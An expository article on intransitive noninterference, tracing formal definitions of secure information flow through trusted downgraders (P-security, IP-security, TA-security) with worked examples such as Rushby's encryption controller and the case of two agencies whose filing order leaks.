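# Intransitive noninterference: letting information out only through a trusted downgrader

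## Noninterference, security domains and the place of release

Noninterference is a definition of security for computer systems. One group of users does not interfere with another when nothing the first group does changes anything the second group can see. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced the definition in *Security Policies and Security Models* so that a designer could state what a system must keep apart without prescribing how. Intransitive noninterference extends it to systems that must let some secret information out, but only through a named component such as a review office or an encryption unit. Information may pass from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C. The policy is called intransitive because permitting the first two flows does not permit the direct one.

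Most earlier work had defined security by access control, meaning rules on who may read or write which file. The best-known rules, those of Bell and La Padula, forbid users to read files above their own clearance or write to files below it. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objected that such rules describe a mechanism and so give no guidance where the mechanism falls short. UT Austin's course slides *Policies and Channels* give a small example. The command "create" makes a new file at the level of whoever issues it, and does nothing if a file of that name already exists. A low-level user L creates the file F0, writes 37 into it and reads it back. If a high-level user H has done nothing, L gets 37. If H created F0 first, L's "create" has no effect, the file stays at H's level, and L cannot read it. Neither user has broken the access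 rules, but L has learnt one bit of H's choosing through what is called a covert channel. Noninterference rules this out because H's command has changed what L sees.

### A machine with two users

The definition needs a model of the system, usually a machine with a set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a set of actions. Each action belongs to a domain, which is anything that performs actions and makes observations, such as a user, a level or a component. Each action leads from any state to exactly one next state. In every state, each domain observes something, which could be a whole screen or a single bit. The notation run(α) means the state that the machine reaches from the initial state by the sequence of actions α, and obs(u, s) means what domain u observes in state s.

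Some authors attach observations to actions instead, so that only the domain that acts receives an output. Van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, showed that noninterference in the two kinds of machine is equivalent in a precise sense. The completeness of obs matters more. Goguen and Meseguer assume that obs covers everything the system reveals to a user. They leave aside whatever users learn by other routes, the authentication of users, and inferences of forbidden facts from facts that users may legitimately know. If the modeller leaves response times out of obs, a proof of noninterference does not rule out leaks through response times.

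A policy is a relation between domains. The arrow u → v means that u may directly influence v, and a missing arrow forbids direct influence. Every domain has an arrow to itself, because a domain always has information about itself. For a secret user H and a public user L, the usual policy includes L → H but not H → L.

To test a machine against a policy, take a sequence of actions α and an observer v, and delete from α every action by a domain that has no arrow to v. The remainder is purge(α, v). The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every domain v,

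obs(v, run(α)) = obs(v, run(purge(α, v))).

In other words, each domain observes exactly what it would have observed if only the domains permitted to influence it had acted. Later authors, including van der Meyden (2012) in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, call this condition P-security. It is equivalent to requiring that any two sequences with the same purge give v the same observation, because purging a sequence a second time removes nothing more.

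A lecture in UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) gives a short example run on a machine with two bits, the first secret and the second public. Heidi is the secret user, and Lucy, the public user, observes only the second bit. The command xor1 flips both bits, whoever issues it, and xor0 leaves both unchanged. The machine starts at (0, 1). The policy has no arrow from Heidi to Lucy, so purging the run for Lucy deletes both of Heidi's commands.

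| Sequence | States after each action | Lucy's final observation |
|---|---|---|
| Heidi xor0, Lucy xor1, Heidi xor1 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| Purged for Lucy: Lucy xor1 | (1, 0) | 0 |

Lucy observes 1 in the full run and 0 in the purged one. The definition covers all runs, so this one failure makes the machine insecure.

If Heidi's commands instead act only on the secret bit, the public bit depends only on how often Lucy has issued xor1. The purge for Lucy keeps all of her commands, so she observes the same thing after any command sequence as after its purged version. Lucy's commands still flip the secret bit, but the policy permits this because it has an arrow from Lucy to Heidi.

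Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues (2018), in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference*, describe the attacker this test assumes, who makes subtle deductions from what the system shows without breaking into anything. In a P-secure system, such an attacker can deduce nothing about the secret domains' actions, because the observations would have been the same had those domains never acted.

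### Multilevel policies

Multilevel security applies to computers the way governments classified paper documents. It uses an ordered set of labels, such as public and secret. Each domain has one label as its clearance, and u → v holds exactly when the clearance of v is at least as high as that of u, so information may flow up but not down. The order can be partial, with some labels neither above nor below each other. This allows for compartments, such as two secret projects between which no information may flow.

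Rushby proved that these policies are exactly the transitive ones. Every such policy is transitive because "at least as high as" is a transitive relation. Conversely, given any transitive policy, one can put two domains into the same class whenever arrows run both ways between them. The classes serve as labels, and one class lies below another when some domain in the first has an arrow to some domain in the second. Transitivity ensures that the choice of members doesn't matter. Two different classes cannot lie below each other, because their members would then have arrows both ways and belong to the same class. The labels are therefore partially ordered, and the policy they define has the same arrows as the original. Rushby credits an essentially similar result to Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which derives an ordered structure of security classes from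 the meaning of information flow.

So a requirement that no assignment of clearances can express has to be an intransitive policy; there is nothing else for it to be.

Such requirements are common. Under a strict multilevel policy, what happens at the secret level can never affect what a public observer sees, and few organisations could work like that. Eggert and colleagues mention battle plans, which have to reach the people who will carry them out, and freedom-of-information requests, which an office answers by publishing a reviewed document. Encrypted messages are a less obvious case, because changing the plaintext changes the bits sent over the public network. Strictly by the definition, that is interference, even if nobody on the network can read the message.

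The remedy is a downgrader, a trusted domain D between the secret domain H and the public domain L. In van der Meyden's version, the policy for the freedom-of-information office has H → D and D → L for the release, L → H for the ordinary upward flow, and L → D so that the public can send in requests. It has no arrow H → L. If the policy had to be transitive, H → D and D → L would imply H → L. Because L → H is already in place, all three domains would then end up in one class, and the policy would no longer protect any secrets.

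The system's designer decides where to place the downgraders. Eggert and colleagues draw a system with three levels and two downgraders, one from top secret to secret and the other from secret to public, so a top-secret fact needs two separate reviews before it can reach the public. Rushby draws a single downgrader that serves all the levels, so one review is enough.

An older remedy was to exempt a "trusted process" from the multilevel rule. Goguen and Meseguer thought this needlessly dangerous, because the process could then do anything to the system's resources. They wanted a precise policy for how such a process interacts with the rest of the system, and they proposed noninterference as the language for stating it. They were right to want one, but the purge was the wrong tool for intransitive policies, because it deletes H's actions even after D has properly passed them on.

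### What, who, where and when

Declassification is the deliberate release of secret information. Ordinary programs do this, as when a payroll system publishes an average salary or a log-in screen rejects a password and so reveals that the guess was wrong. By the 2000s, researchers had proposed many definitions of acceptable release, but it was unclear how they related to each other. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sorted them along four dimensions.

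"What" concerns which part of a secret, or how much of it, may be released, such as at most four digits of a credit card number. "Who" concerns which party controls the release, so that an attacker cannot take over the mechanism. "Where" concerns the place in the system where release may happen. "When" concerns the timing of release, such as releasing a software key only after payment arrives.

A rule on one dimension can leave another unrestricted. In Sabelfeld and Sands's example of the four digits, if the rule does not specify who chooses them, an attacker can ask for different digits at each purchase and put the whole number together.

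Under "where", Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish places among security levels from places in the code. Rules of the first kind fix the path that information must take from level to level. Rules of the second kind fix which statements of a program may release information, typically those that the programmer has marked with a word such as "declassify". The trusted downgrader belongs to the first kind, since the policy H → D → L names a domain but does not specify the instructions that D executes. Intransitive noninterference is the common way to express rules about paths between levels. Sabelfeld and Sands add that a place in the code can loosely be seen as a simple case of the same idea, with the marked statements acting as the declassifying level. Heiko Mantel and Sands had earlier combined the two by tying intransitive flows between levels to particular points in a program.

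The two lines of research still differ in what they protect. Work on programs usually protects the values in the secret part of memory, while the machine model above protects the occurrence of secret actions, meaning whether H did something at all.

A rule about where information may be released also doesn't govern what the downgrader does with it. A review office that copied every secret file onto its public website would still respect the arrows H → D and D → L. Eggert and colleagues state that intransitive policies express only the architecture of information flow, and that the trusted components must enforce further rules. These rules make up a component's local policy, which specifies what the component must check in, or do to, the information it lets through.

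### Secrecy and integrity

The definition of P-security concerns influence and does not mention secrets, so a missing arrow from u to v can serve two purposes. If u holds confidential material, the missing arrow protects secrecy by keeping any information in u from reaching v. It also protects integrity when u is unreliable or hostile, because nothing u does can corrupt v.

Several of Goguen and Meseguer's first examples are of the second sort. One requires that the commands that create, write, modify or delete a certain file not interfere with user u. Then what u reads from the file never changes, and if the file did not exist at the start, u will always find that it does not exist. Another example gives the security officer sole control of the table of permissions through a single assertion, that the commands that alter the table have no effect on anyone when other users issue them.

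Integrity policies also need exceptions, because data from an untrusted source often has to become trusted at some point, for example once a program has verified a digital signature. This is called endorsement, and Sabelfeld and Sands treat it as the counterpart of declassification, with the same four dimensions. A policy with the arrows Internet → Checker and Checker → Controller, and none from Internet to Controller, has the same shape as the downgrader policy, but its middle domain endorses data instead of declassifying it. Sabelfeld and Sands also cite work by Peng Li and Steve Zdancewic in which the correspondence fails at points that depend on whether the code itself deserves trust.

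A downgrader usually faces both problems at once. In the freedom-of-information office, the arrow L → D lets the public send requests, so a member of the public can influence which documents D takes up and, if D is careless, what D releases. Robust declassification, one of the "who" conditions that Sabelfeld and Sands describe, addresses this danger by requiring that an attacker who can act on the system cannot learn more about its secrets than one who only watches.

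## The encryption controller: release only through named components

An end-to-end encryption controller sits between a computer that handles secret messages and a public network. Rushby uses it as the model case of a system that may release information only through named components. His controller has four components, called Red, Crypto, Bypass and Black. Red receives plaintext messages and splits each one, sending the body to Crypto and the header to Bypass. Crypto encrypts the body. Bypass passes the header on in plaintext because the network's switches have to read it to route the message. Black joins the header to the encrypted body and sends both to the network.

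The requirement is that information gets from Red to Black only through Crypto or Bypass. As a policy, it has four arrows:

- Red → Crypto
- Red → Bypass
- Crypto → Black
- Bypass → Black

Apart from each domain's arrow to itself, there are no others. The policy covers outgoing messages only, so nothing flows back from Black.

A drawing of the controller shows no line joining Red directly to Black. In a working controller, the components may share a processor and memory, and Eggert and colleagues point out that it may then be far from obvious whether the system still has the structure in the drawing. A definition of security for this policy has to distinguish between controllers with and without a hidden path from Red to Black.

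### Why the purge does not work here

Goguen and Meseguer's definition can't handle such policies as it stands, although they suggested in 1982 that it could. A run of two actions shows this. Let r be Red's action of taking in a message, and c Crypto's action of encrypting what it has received and handing it to Black. After the run "r c", Black observes a ciphertext. The purge for Black deletes r, because Red has no arrow to Black, and keeps c. In the purged run Crypto has nothing to encrypt, so Black observes no ciphertext. The two observations differ, so the controller fails P-security, as does every controller that ever delivers a message, however good its encryption.

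In Rushby's terms, forbidding Red → Black is too strong a requirement, but allowing it is too weak. With the arrow added, all four domains have an arrow to Black, so the purge for Black deletes nothing, and the condition on Black's observations compares each run with itself. A controller with a wire straight from Red to the network would therefore pass.

Rushby then asked what, if anything, an intransitive policy means under the purge. Take three domains with A → B and B → C but no arrow from A to C. P-security requires C to observe the same thing whether or not A has acted. B may receive from A and send to C, but nothing it sends to C can depend on what it received from A. In the controller, the Crypto unit's output could not depend on its input. The only sensible reading is that B consists of two isolated halves, B1, which receives from A, and B2, which sends to C. But then it would be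 more natural to call them two domains and write the policy as A → B1 and B2 → C, which is trivially transitive because no arrow starts where another ends. Rushby concluded that intransitive policies have no useful interpretation under the original definition.

### Channel control, assured pipelines and multidomain security

The requirement is a little older than noninterference. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed that designers think of a secure system as a distributed one. Its security would come partly from the physical separation of its components and partly from trusted functions inside some of them, which mediate what passes between the rest. He called this kind of policy "channel control". At first he could offer a way to verify such a policy but not to state it. The verifier removed the mechanisms that provided the intended channels, then proved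 that the remaining components were completely isolated from each other. Rushby later wrote that this method had a subtle flaw, and he credited a 1989 note by Jeremy Jacob with finding it.

W. E. Boebert and R. Y. Kain reached the same kind of policy from the problem of labelling printed output. They worked on the Secure Ada Target, a Honeywell project to build a machine that would exceed the US Department of Defense's highest security class. Their 1985 paper *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* appears in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, edited by Katzke and Ruthberg (1989). The Department's criteria required a system to label whatever it exported with the right security level. For printed output, this means a classification at the top and bottom of every page. One module, the labeller, inserts the labels,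 and an output module, which must accept only labelled files, sends them to the printer.

Boebert and Kain called such an arrangement an assured pipeline, meaning a security-relevant subsystem that data cannot avoid on the way from a given source to a given destination. A cryptographic subsystem was their other example. To prove a pipeline secure, one has to show that

1. data cannot bypass the subsystem,
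2. nobody can undo or alter its work afterwards, for instance by stripping off the labels between the labeller and the printer, and
3. the subsystem does its work correctly, so that the label matches the file's real level.

Only the third can be proved by examining the subsystem's program. The other two depend on what every other program in the machine can do, so they need a rule that the whole system enforces.

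The usual candidate for such a rule was a set of integrity levels, under which information may flow only from higher integrity to lower. Boebert and Kain considered the possible ways to assign levels to labelled and unlabelled files. If both have the same level, the rule treats them the same, and a hostile program can remove labels or send unlabelled files to the output module. Giving labelled files a lower level has the same defects. Giving them a higher level is the intuitive choice, but then information flows upward in integrity at each step of the pipeline, so each module needs an exemption from the rule. Secrecy levels don't help either, because labelling doesn't change a file's secrecy level.

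Their alternative, type enforcement, drops the ordering. The machine gives each file a type, such as "labelled" or "unlabelled", and each running program a domain, which records the subsystem it currently belongs to. A table lists which domains may read or write which types. If only the labeller's domain may write labelled files, and the output module may read only those files, then data can reach the output module only through the labeller. The table is in effect the intransitive policy User → Labeller → Printer, with no arrow from User to Printer.

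Goguen and Meseguer had meanwhile seen that their original definition did not cover such cases. In 1984 they published several extensions, including conditional noninterference. Mullins, in *Nondeterministic Admissible Interference*, describes its intuitive meaning: at any point in a run, nothing the high-level users have done since the downgrader's last action affects the low-level users. This is very close to the definition that later authors adopted. Rushby nevertheless credits J. Thomas Haigh and William Young with the first really satisfactory treatment. They argued that one must look at the entire run after an action before deciding whether to delete it. The two approaches may differ little, since *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (2010) showed that conditional policies can express every intransitive policy, using only conditions on what happens after an action, and that the resulting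 purge is the same as the one for intransitive policies.

Haigh and Young, also writing for the Secure Ada Target, presented their definition in 1986 and, in a more polished form, in *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (1987). They stated one noninterference condition for the machine's multilevel policy and an analogous one for type enforcement, which they called multidomain security. They reported that an abstract model of the machine satisfied both. Rushby later rejected their method of proof but kept the definition. He made their informal description of the deletable actions precise and observed that channel control, type enforcement and multidomain security all had intransitive policies, unlike multilevel security.

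### Deleting only what no chain connects

The fix is to delete an action by H only if no later action could have carried its effects to the observer along permitted arrows. This keeps Red's action r in the run "r c", because Crypto acts after it and has an arrow to Black, but removes r from the run "c r", where neither Crypto nor Bypass acts after it.

Two functions make this precise. The function sources takes a run and an observer u and returns the set of domains from which a chain of permitted influences within that run leads to u. In the definition, ε is the empty run, aα is the run that starts with action a and continues with α, and dom(a) is the domain that performs a.

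sources(ε, u) = {u}

sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}, if dom(a) → v for some v in sources(α, u)

sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u), otherwise.

The intransitive purge then keeps exactly the actions whose domains are sources at the point where they act:

ipurge(ε, u) = ε

ipurge(aα, u) = a ipurge(α, u), if dom(a) is in sources(aα, u)

ipurge(aα, u) = ipurge(α, u), otherwise.

A machine is IP-secure if, for every run α and every domain u,

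obs(u, run(α)) = obs(u, run(ipurge(α, u))).

The only change from P-security is that ipurge has taken the place of purge.

The definition is easiest to compute from the end of the run, because whether an action stays depends on what comes after it. Van der Meyden gives an equivalent version that works backwards, starting with a set that contains only the observer. At each action, it checks whether the acting domain has an arrow to some member of the set. If so, it keeps the action and adds the domain to the set; otherwise, it removes the action.

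In this example, the policy is H → D → L, L is the observer, h is an action by H, and d is an action by D. In the run "h d", the last action is d. It stays because D has an arrow to L, and D joins the set. H has an arrow to D, so h stays too. In "d h", the last action is h. The set contains only L at that point, and H has no arrow to L, so h is removed and only d is left. The longer run "h1 h2 d h3" combines the two cases.

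| Action, from the end | Set before the step | Arrow into the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | {L} | none | delete |
| d | {L} | D → L | keep, add D |
| h2 | {D, L} | H → D | keep, add H |
| h1 | {H, D, L} | H → D | keep |

The intransitive purge of "h1 h2 d h3" is therefore "h1 h2 d".

The actions in the chain must occur in the right order. If top-secret information must pass through one downgrader to the secret level and through another from there to the public, the policy is T → D1 → S → D2 → L. For L, all four actions survive in the run "t d1 s d2", but only d2 survives in "t d2 s d1", because D2 acted before D1 and S did.

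For transitive policies, the two definitions of security agree. In such a policy, every chain of arrows from one domain to another comes with a direct arrow, so each domain in the set has a direct arrow to the observer, and the intransitive purge keeps the same actions as the ordinary one. Rushby took this agreement as evidence that Haigh and Young had found the natural generalisation. He called it a historical accident that the transitive theory came first, and recommended treating it as a special case of the intransitive one.

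For intransitive policies, IP-security is weaker than P-security. The intransitive purge keeps every action by a domain with a direct arrow to u, so applying the ordinary purge to ipurge(α, u) gives the same result as applying it to α. A P-secure machine must therefore show u the same thing after α as after ipurge(α, u), so it is also IP-secure.

The converse fails, and a machine from Eggert and colleagues shows why it should. Its policy is H → D → L, and each domain has one action (h, d and l). Each domain also observes one bit, which starts at 0 and records whether H has ever performed h. H and D see the bit change to 1 as soon as h happens, but L sees the change only when D next performs d. Intuitively the machine is secure, since information about H reaches L only through D, as the policy allows.

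The system is not P-secure. The runs "h d l" and "d l" have the same purge for L, namely "d l", but L observes 1 after the first and 0 after the second. These runs do not violate IP-security, because the intransitive purge leaves both unchanged, and L may observe different things after runs whose purges differ.

We still have to check every other run. L's bit is 1 exactly when some h comes before some d. The intransitive purge for L keeps every d and every h that comes before the last d, so it never changes the bit. The bits of H and D depend only on whether h has occurred. Both domains have an arrow from H, so their purges keep every h and leave their bits unchanged. The machine is therefore IP-secure.

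IP-security became the usual definition of security for intransitive policies. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) reports that several large projects have verified intransitive policies in separation kernels, the small operating-system cores that keep a system's components apart. But IP-security accepts some systems it should reject. Van der Meyden found cases where the observer learns the order of secret events without permission, and the run "h1 h2 d h3" shows a simpler problem.

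### One release covers the whole past

In that run D acts once, and the intransitive purge keeps both h1 and h2. Suppose H has filed two reports, and d is D's decision to release the first one. A faulty server that publishes every report on file whenever D acts would show the public both. The server is still IP-secure, because what L observes depends only on the reports filed before D's last action, and the purge keeps all of those.

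The functions sources and ipurge use only the domain of an action, so their results don't depend on which report D approved, or even on whether d was a decision to release anything. D might have opened a file or changed its password. Any single act of D permits the release of everything H did before it, so the faulty server must withhold only h3, the report H filed after D's last act.

Pinsky's *Absorbing Covers and Intransitive Non-Interference* works through the labeller and the printer in the same way. The user can read (r) and write (w), and the labeller can label (l). For the printer, nothing is kept from the run "r w r", because the labeller has not acted. Everything is kept from "r w l w" except the last write. This is correct if l labelled the file the user had just written. But actions in this model do not specify a file, so the result would be the same if the labeller had labelled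 a different one.

According to Mullins, Roscoe and Goldsmith objected in *What is intransitive noninterference?* (1999) that the standard definition is undesirably permissive, because it lets the effects of "too many" high-level actions become visible after one downgrading action. They proposed a different definition, based on whether the low-level view of the system is deterministic, but it is not clear that this helps. Van der Meyden found that under certain circumstances their definitions amount to P-security, which prevents L from ever learning about H through D, and under others to ITO-security, which lets D pass on only what D has itself observed.

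The objection is right about what the definition permits, but a rule about domains alone probably couldn't do better. To reject the faulty server, the definition would have to take into account which of H's actions D's decision was about, and that concerns what may be released, not where. A defender of IP-security can reasonably reply that the policy names D as trusted and leaves the choice of what to release to D. This reply is adequate if the only possible fault is a bad choice by D, but it doesn't address the server's fault, which is to override a good choice.

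How much IP-security protects depends on how often the downgrader acts. In an IP-secure machine, L learns nothing about what H has done since D last acted. If D is a review office that acts once a month, this protects up to a month of H's activity at a time. An encryption controller handles a steady stream of messages, and Crypto and Bypass act on every one. If Bypass passes a thousand headers a second, the definition protects Red's activity for only about a thousandth of a second, after which the arrows allow Black to learn all of it. IP-security still guarantees that nothing Red does can change Black's view until Crypto or Bypass next acts.

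### What Crypto and Bypass must do themselves

A Crypto unit that passed its input to Black unencrypted would respect every arrow, as does the review office that copies its secret files onto its website. Rushby says in a footnote that specifying what these components must do is a separate problem. That requirement is the third property in Boebert and Kain's list, the correctness of the subsystem. The missing arrows ensure the other two.

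Eggert and colleagues describe how the controller's security depends on both the arrows and the local policies of Crypto and Bypass. Crypto's policy is to encrypt everything it outputs. Bypass has a more detailed policy, which sets out the structure and content that a header may have. Both components should be simple enough for someone to verify that they follow these policies. Red needs no such verification, even if it contains Trojan horses (hostile code hidden in a program that people use for something else), because everything it sends out has to pass through Crypto or Bypass. Black needs none either, because it works at a low security level and everything it receives should already be fit for the public network. If the arrows hold and both components follow their local policies, only encrypted bodies and permitted headers leave the controller.

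Bypass is harder to trust than Crypto. Crypto applies the same rule to every message, whatever its content. If the algorithm and its implementation are sound and the key stays secret, a listener on the network cannot read the body, regardless of what Red put into it. Encryption still leaves the body with a visible length, which hostile code in Red can vary to send a signal. But Crypto can address this with a uniform rule too, such as padding all bodies to the same length.

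Bypass can't use a rule of that kind, because headers must stay readable and must differ for messages to reach different places. It can check that a header has the right format and names a permitted destination, but not why Red chose that destination. Suppose Bypass accepts only 16 different headers. Hostile code in Red can use a scheme, known to a listener, that assigns a different four-bit value to each header. Every message then carries four bits of secret information in plaintext, so 32 messages are enough to send a 128-bit encryption key. Each header satisfies the local policy, and the flow follows the arrows Red → Bypass → Black.

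A stricter policy narrows the channel. With two permitted headers, it carries one bit per message, so sending the same key takes 128 messages. With only one permitted header, the choice of header carries no information, but every message has to go to the same place.

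## Two downgraders and the order of secret events

A local policy can govern only the information that a trusted component has. IP-security accepts some systems in which the observer learns a secret that no trusted component has, and there a local policy is no help. Van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, worked through the standard example, which he had first published a year earlier. It has two secret domains, H1 and H2, each with its own downgrader, and a public domain L that collects what the downgraders release:

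- H1 → D1 → L
- H2 → D2 → L

Suppose H1 and H2 are two agencies that file secret reports on the same server, D1 and D2 are their release offices, and L is a public website. The action h1 files a report from H1, and d1 releases what H1 has filed. The actions h2 and d2 do the same for H2. The website lists the released reports in the order the agencies filed them. Once both offices have released their reports, any reader knows which agency filed first.

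L's only sources are the two offices, and neither is allowed to know the order of the reports that L has learnt. D1 has no arrow from H2, so it is not allowed to know even whether H2 has filed anything, and the same is true of D2 and H1. If the two offices compared records afterwards, they would find that both agencies had filed, but they still could not put the reports in order, because the model has no clock that both can read.

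### Why IP-security accepts the system

Eggert and colleagues reduce the example to a small machine. L observes 0 until some d1 has followed an h1 and some d2 has followed an h2. From then on, L observes 1 if the first h1 came before the first h2, and 2 if it came after. The other domains observe 0 in every state.

Working back from the end of the run "h1 h2 d1 d2", the intransitive purge for L keeps all four actions. It keeps d2 and d1 because D2 and D1 have arrows to L, h2 because D2 acts after it, and h1 because D1 acts after it. It keeps all four actions of "h2 h1 d1 d2" for the same reasons. Each run is therefore its own purge, and the two purges differ in the order of h1 and h2. IP-security requires equal observations only after runs with equal purges, so it allows L to observe 1 after the first run and 2 after the second.

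The purge for L keeps every h1 followed by some d1 and every h2 followed by some d2, and it preserves their order. L's observation depends only on these actions and their order, so any two runs with the same purge give L the same observation. The remaining domains observe only 0, so the machine is IP-secure.

The fault is that the purge returns the actions that L may know about as a sequence, which fixes the order of all of them.

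### A tree of permitted transmissions

Van der Meyden's remedy is to record what each domain could have passed on at the moment it acted. The function ta, short for "transmission of information about actions", takes a run and a domain u and returns the most that u may know about the run. Here αa is the run α followed by the action a:

ta(ε, u) = ε

ta(αa, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) → u

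ta(αa, u) = ta(α, u), otherwise.

If the acting domain has no arrow to u, u's value stays the same. If it has one, u's new value is a triple made up of what u could know before, what the acting domain could know before, and the action. The first two entries may be triples too, so the value is a tree with an action at each branching point and ε at the leaves.

A machine is TA-secure if, for all runs α and β and every domain u,

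if ta(α, u) = ta(β, u), then obs(u, run(α)) = obs(u, run(β)).

Few real components would pass on all the information they are allowed to have each time they act. In the definition, the tree is an upper limit on what a domain may observe.

The two runs in the example differ only in their first two actions, so the trees need computing only up to there:

| Run so far | ta for D1 | ta for D2 | ta for L |
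|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (ε,ε,h1) | ε | ε |
| h1 h2 | (ε,ε,h1) | (ε,ε,h2) | ε |
| h2 | ε | (ε,ε,h2) | ε |
| h2 h1 | (ε,ε,h1) | (ε,ε,h2) | ε |

After two actions, D1, D2 and L each have the same tree in both runs. Next comes d1, which adds D1's tree to L's and gives L (ε,(ε,ε,h1),d1). D2's tree stays as it was, because D1 has no arrow to D2. Then d2 adds D2's tree, and L ends both runs with

((ε,(ε,ε,h1),d1),(ε,ε,h2),d2).

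TA-security therefore requires L to observe the same thing after both runs. L observes 1 after one run and 2 after the other, so the machine is not TA-secure.

The run "h1 d1 h2 d2" also gives L this tree, so L is not even allowed to learn whether H2 filed its report before or after D1 released H1's. L is allowed to learn whether D1 or D2 acted first. If d2 comes before d1, L gets a different tree, ((ε,(ε,ε,h2),d2),(ε,ε,h1),d1).

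TA-security is stricter than IP-security, because two runs with the same intransitive purge for u always have the same tree for u. For transitive policies the two definitions agree. TA-security does not rule out the faulty server that publishes every report on file whenever D acts, since D's tree contains all of H's earlier reports and any action by D may pass the whole tree to L. Chong and van der Meyden partly address this in *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (2014). They extend TA-security by attaching to an arrow a function that limits what may pass along it, so that the definition includes the local policy.

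### Actions that nobody could put in order

The tree is exact but awkward to read. Eggert and colleagues found a more direct description of what TA-security adds. Let a and b be two actions that directly follow each other in a run, and let u be the observer. Then a and b are swappable for u if there is no domain that has arrows from both the domain of a and the domain of b, and that either is u or acts at some point from a onwards. Only a domain with both arrows can see directly which action came first, and a domain other than u must act before u can learn the order from it.

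Every domain has an arrow to itself, so two actions by the same domain are never swappable. Two actions by different domains are also not swappable if either domain has an arrow to the other.

In the example, H1 has arrows only to itself and D1, and H2 has arrows only to itself and D2. No domain receives an arrow from both H1 and H2, so h1 and h2 are swappable. The actions d1 and d2 are not, because both downgraders have an arrow to L.

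Eggert and colleagues proved that two runs give u the same tree exactly when their intransitive purges for u can be turned into each other by exchanging swappable neighbours. It follows that a machine is TA-secure if and only if

1. it is IP-secure, and
2. from every reachable state, exchanging two swappable actions leaves the observer's later observations unchanged.

So TA-security is IP-security plus a ban on learning an order that no permitted intermediary could have reported.

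This test also exposes a leak in a system with only one downgrader, an example from *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2012). The policy is H → D → L, and L observes different things after "h l d" and "l h d". The intransitive purge for L leaves both runs unchanged, so IP-security permits the difference. But the policy doesn't allow D to know about L's action l, so D cannot tell L whether h came before or after l. The actions h and l are swappable, and TA-security rejects the system.

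The result is different in the freedom-of-information office because its policy also has the arrow L → D. D now has arrows from both H and L and acts after h and l, so the two actions are no longer swappable and D may pass their order to L. For the same reason, the two agencies' filing order would not be secret if a single office handled both. Before applying TA-security, a designer who wants the order released has to specify a component that may have access to it.

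### What the downgraders know together

The intuitive objection to IP-security was that the two offices could not have worked out the order even by comparing records. Van der Meyden made this precise using distributed knowledge, a notion from the logic of knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could deduce it by pooling what they know. Formally, the fact must hold in every run that looks the same as the actual one to every member. Each member remembers everything it has done and observed, but cannot tell how long an observation lasted.

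If a system respects its policy, whatever L knows about other domains should be distributed knowledge among the domains with an arrow to L, since L has no other source. Van der Meyden tested this on a machine in which each domain observes its own intransitive purge, the most that IP-security allows. In both of the runs above, D1 sees nothing, then sees h1, and then acts, and D2 does the same with h2. Both runs look the same to each downgrader, so the order of h1 and h2 is not distributed knowledge between them, yet L knows it.

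As it stands, though, this test also rejects harmless systems. Suppose two public users, L1 and L2, each have an arrow to a secret user H, who observes all their actions. After "l1 l2", H knows that L1 acted first. L1 and L2 cannot deduce this by pooling their records, because neither has seen the other act. The system therefore fails the test, even though it is P-secure.

Van der Meyden's repair adds to the pool the order in which the group's members acted. L1 and L2 can then reconstruct what H knows. The repair doesn't fix IP-security, because D1 acts before D2 in both runs, so the order of their actions gives no information about h1 and h2.

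The reading fits TA-security if the pool also contains what each source was permitted to know at its last action, whether or not the source had observed it. Van der Meyden proved that, with this pool, whatever a domain in a TA-secure system knows about the others is distributed knowledge among its direct sources, provided that the policy has no cycles. In a cycle, a domain can influence its own sources. It can then deduce more than they could by combining what it knows of these effects with the information it receives from them.

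The encryption controller meets that condition because its policy has no cycles, but the freedom-of-information office does not, because arrows run both ways between L and D. Van der Meyden left policies with cycles to later work, so this argument for TA-security applies only by analogy to an office that answers requests.

Even when the policy has no cycles, a system can pass the distributed-knowledge test and still be insecure. Van der Meyden gave a detailed example for the stricter TO-security and noted that a similar one exists for TA-security. In the detailed example, L learns whether its own first action came before H's, which the test misses because it covers only L's knowledge of other domains. He therefore strengthened the test by marking the points at which the observer acted. For policies without cycles, the strengthened test is equivalent to TA-security.

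### When the order matters

Engelhardt and colleagues give a natural example of such a policy, in which two machines exchange messages over the internet and each has a secret domain whose data must pass through that machine's own encryption domain. The network corresponds to L. The order of secret events can leak only through something that both secret domains use, such as a shared disk, a common queue or a log that a later program sorts.

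The harm from such a leak depends on what the order implies. If H1 and H2 are rival laboratories that store their notebooks on the same server, the order of their entries shows who made a discovery first. Each laboratory may be happy to publish the discovery without revealing who was first. If the two agencies file unrelated reports, a reader learns one bit, which is probably of no interest. But if a system leaks the order of every pair of events over several years, the reader can reconstruct a joint timeline of two organisations that the policy keeps apart.

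Neither office chose to release the order of the secret events, because neither knew it. D1 can withhold h1, but once it has released h1 it cannot withhold the order. A defender of IP-security could say that the order is a minor detail of the reports, which both offices chose to release. But the argument for trusting the downgraders was that they could decide what goes out, and they could not decide this detail separately.

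The appeal to clocks is more serious, because real offices have clocks and two dated records are easy to put in order. The model can represent a clock as an extra domain C, whose only action is a tick and which has an arrow to every other domain. If a tick falls between h1 and h2, each downgrader's tree shows on which side of the tick its own agency acted. L's trees for the two orders then differ, and TA-security lets L know the order. If both events fall between the same two ticks, their order stays secret. So if the designer puts the clock into the policy, the definitions differ only on events too close together for the offices' clocks to separate.

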